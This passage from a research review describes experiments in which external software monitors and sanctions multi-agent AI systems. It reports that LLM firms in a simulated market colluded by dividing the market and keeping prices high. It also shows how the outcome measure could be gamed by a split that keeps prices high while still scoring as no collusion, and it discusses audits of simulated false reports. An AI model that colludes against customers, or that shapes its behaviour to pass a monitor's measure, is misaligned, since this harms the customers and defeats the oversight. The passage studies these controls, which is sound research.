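- **Institutional:** software watches the market and imposes sanctions.

In the institutional regime, one program checks for four signs of collusion: firms that change output together, firms whose output stays too similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialise too much. Another program moves an offending firm from good standing to a warning, then to fines, then to suspension. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and can rise to 100%, with a minimum of 200 dollars. Firms can return to good standing by changing their behaviour. Every round, each firm receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

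The designers' condition for deterrence is:

`p · S ≥ Δπ`

Here p is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to sanctions, S is the expected loss from those sanctions, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the market above, the extra profit is 356 dollars a round. If the chance of sanctions were one in four, the expected loss would have to be at least 1,424 dollars. Even at the lowest rate, a fine would leave a firm that had divided the market with 1,170 dollars for that round, less than it would earn by competing.

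The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, giving six configurations. Each configuration had five runs in each of three batches, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

The outcome measure is a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceed their levels at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. In the example, complete division raises concentration by 86% and specialisation by 267%, and either increase alone is enough for tier 4.

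| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition did not reliably help. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played against itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. In the other four configurations, the mean tier changed by at most 0.2.

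The institution lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. A statistical test that treats each configuration as one observation gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six observations. But the threat of sanctions alone was not enough. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions of firms, and only nine of the 90 runs had no sanctions.

### How far the market results go

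The fall in tiers partly reflects how the experiment measures collusion. The institution penalises concentration and specialisation and uses notices to tell firms to diversify, and the tier also measures concentration and specialisation. The firms clearly responded to the rules, but their customers may not have benefited as much.

Suppose instead that each firm makes 30 units of A and 30 of B. Both prices are 70 dollars, as high as under complete division, and each firm earns 1,500 dollars, more than it would by competing. Yet the run would count as tier 0 because neither firm specialises. The check for firms whose output stays too similar might detect this scheme, but the outcome measure would not. Reporting the prices customers paid would have shown whether the firms were keeping prices high. Profits are a poor substitute because the fines also reduce them.

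The main comparison also leaves the cause of the improvement uncertain, because the institutional regime added fines, regular feedback, advice and news of the rival's status at once. A fourth regime, with the same notices but no fines, would show how much of the effect came from the fines.

The experiment supports the general idea that rules work better when software outside the agents attaches consequences to them. It does not test how Electronic Institutions do this, because the states in its graph describe a firm's legal standing rather than the state of a conversation, as they would in a scene. Except during a suspension, the institution in the experiment accepts any quantities the firms choose within their capacity. A scene that checked only the form of the firms' messages would accept a choice of 60 units of A and none of B.

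A designer could build something similar in an Electronic Institution by recording each firm's standing as an attribute, having a staff agent examine the market, and using one of the later norm languages for the fines. This would help with collusion that agents arrange outside the institution, which the basic framework does not address. The institution in the experiment acts on the public results, so it needs no evidence of an agreement. However, it may fine firms that specialise for honest reasons, such as lower costs.

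### When rules help more than a better model

A designer whose group of agents performs badly could add rules or use a more capable model. The August 2026 study *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* compares these options. It defines an institution broadly, as outside rules about who sees which information, which reports count, and how the group keeps and presents its shared record.

In one task, the group has to identify the right answer among 12 by combining 16 clue cards. One card might rule out answers K and E. The rules assign four different cards to each of four workers, check each transcription against its card, and merge the results into one table. With these rules, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved every trial, 58 percentage points more than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B solved without them using the same number of model calls. The larger model reasoned from partial views of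 the cards and could not compensate for clues that were never combined.

In another task, several reports repeated the same mistake. The small model checked each claim against the original record instead of following the majority, and scored 68 points higher than the larger model.

In a further test, one report had the correct format but contradicted its source, so checking the format alone could not catch the error. Checking reports against the source improved accuracy by 50 points over checking only their format. This matters for Electronic Institutions because a scene can check a message against its pattern and recorded values, but not whether a new statement about the world is true. For example, a message that gives the wrong weight for a box of cod may still be admissible.

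The study also simulated agents that could profit from false reports. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. But when auditors could not tell whether a report was false, sanctions did not help at any of the four levels tested.

More capable models sometimes made the rules unnecessary. The study compared valid rules with a version that kept the procedure but removed its useful information. In three tasks, the valid rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 substantially and Gemini 2.5 Pro less. They did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it could work out the same information from the raw records. Each model had only ten trials per task, but the result suggests that designers should retest such rules whenever they change models.

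Better models will not necessarily make Electronic Institutions redundant. These three tasks mostly concern groups that need to organise information, whereas participants in a fish market also have conflicting interests, and a more intelligent buyer may be no more willing to pay. The study provides little evidence about how language models behave when interests conflict. In a pilot with 2,400 decisions, Llama and Mistral models never misreported when they had the opportunity, so the dishonest agents in the audit results are all simulated.

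### Changing the agents and changing the institution

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, investigated which kinds of reliability come from the agents and which from the institution around them. They used Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement where software checks each action an inhabitant attempts against the state of the world. The software either records the action in a permanent ledger or refuses it and gives a reason, much as a scene manager does with a message.

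In one experiment, an outside source told the agents, which were conventional programs rather than language models, about a load of ore that did not exist. In six runs they accepted the story and spent the week trying to act on it, about 900 times per run. The institution refused all 5,455 attempts, which kept the false story out of the ledger but did not stop the agents from wasting effort. In three other runs the agents distrusted the source, rejected the story and wasted no effort.

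In a separate experiment, Marsden and colleagues replaced the inhabitants with a language model, deepseek-v4-flash, for 12 runs. The model claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, and every claim was true, so the institution's check on false claims had nothing to reject. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that the property held, not that the experiment tested it under pressure.

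The language model also responded better to refusals. When another agent had reserved a resource, the model stopped after one, one and three refusals in its three runs. The conventional programs tried again 42, 41 and 39 times, because they were not designed to make use of refusals. The institution's record was equally sound in both cases, but in a busy market the conventional programs would have created far more useless messages to process.

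In six further runs, three with each kind of agent, the researchers shut the agents down mid-task and restarted them. The agents recovered their duties from the institution's records, and no work was accepted twice. AMELI could offer a similar benefit, since each governor stores its agent's obligations outside the agent's own program.

In another group of experiments, researchers kept the agents the same and changed how the institution handled evidence. Saboteurs in the settlement cut the mine's supports at night, and a tribunal later had to decide why a section had collapsed. The researchers added one rule requiring each warning about a section to include the reading it replaced. The tribunal could then distinguish a sudden warning from a long-standing one and knew when to look closely for tool marks.

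| Verdicts on 107 sabotaged sections | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 75 |
| Unexplained | 28 | 28 |
| False accusation | 44 | 4 |

More information did not always improve the verdicts. When the researchers made all tool marks unreadable, a tribunal that could consult the inhabitants' beliefs made 60 false accusations in 102 cases. Without access to those beliefs, it left all 102 cases unexplained. The beliefs became useful when the researchers supplied a truthful eyewitness to the sabotage. Similarly, an Electronic Institution may apply a sanction exactly as specified and still punish an innocent agent if its rules for weighing evidence are poor.

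These results come from a single simulated world, with only three runs for many of the conditions. Marsden and colleagues also note that they gave no capable agent a reason to look for a way around the institution. Traders in an open market would have that reason from the start, just as fishermen at Blanes could avoid commission and tax by selling their fish outside the hall.
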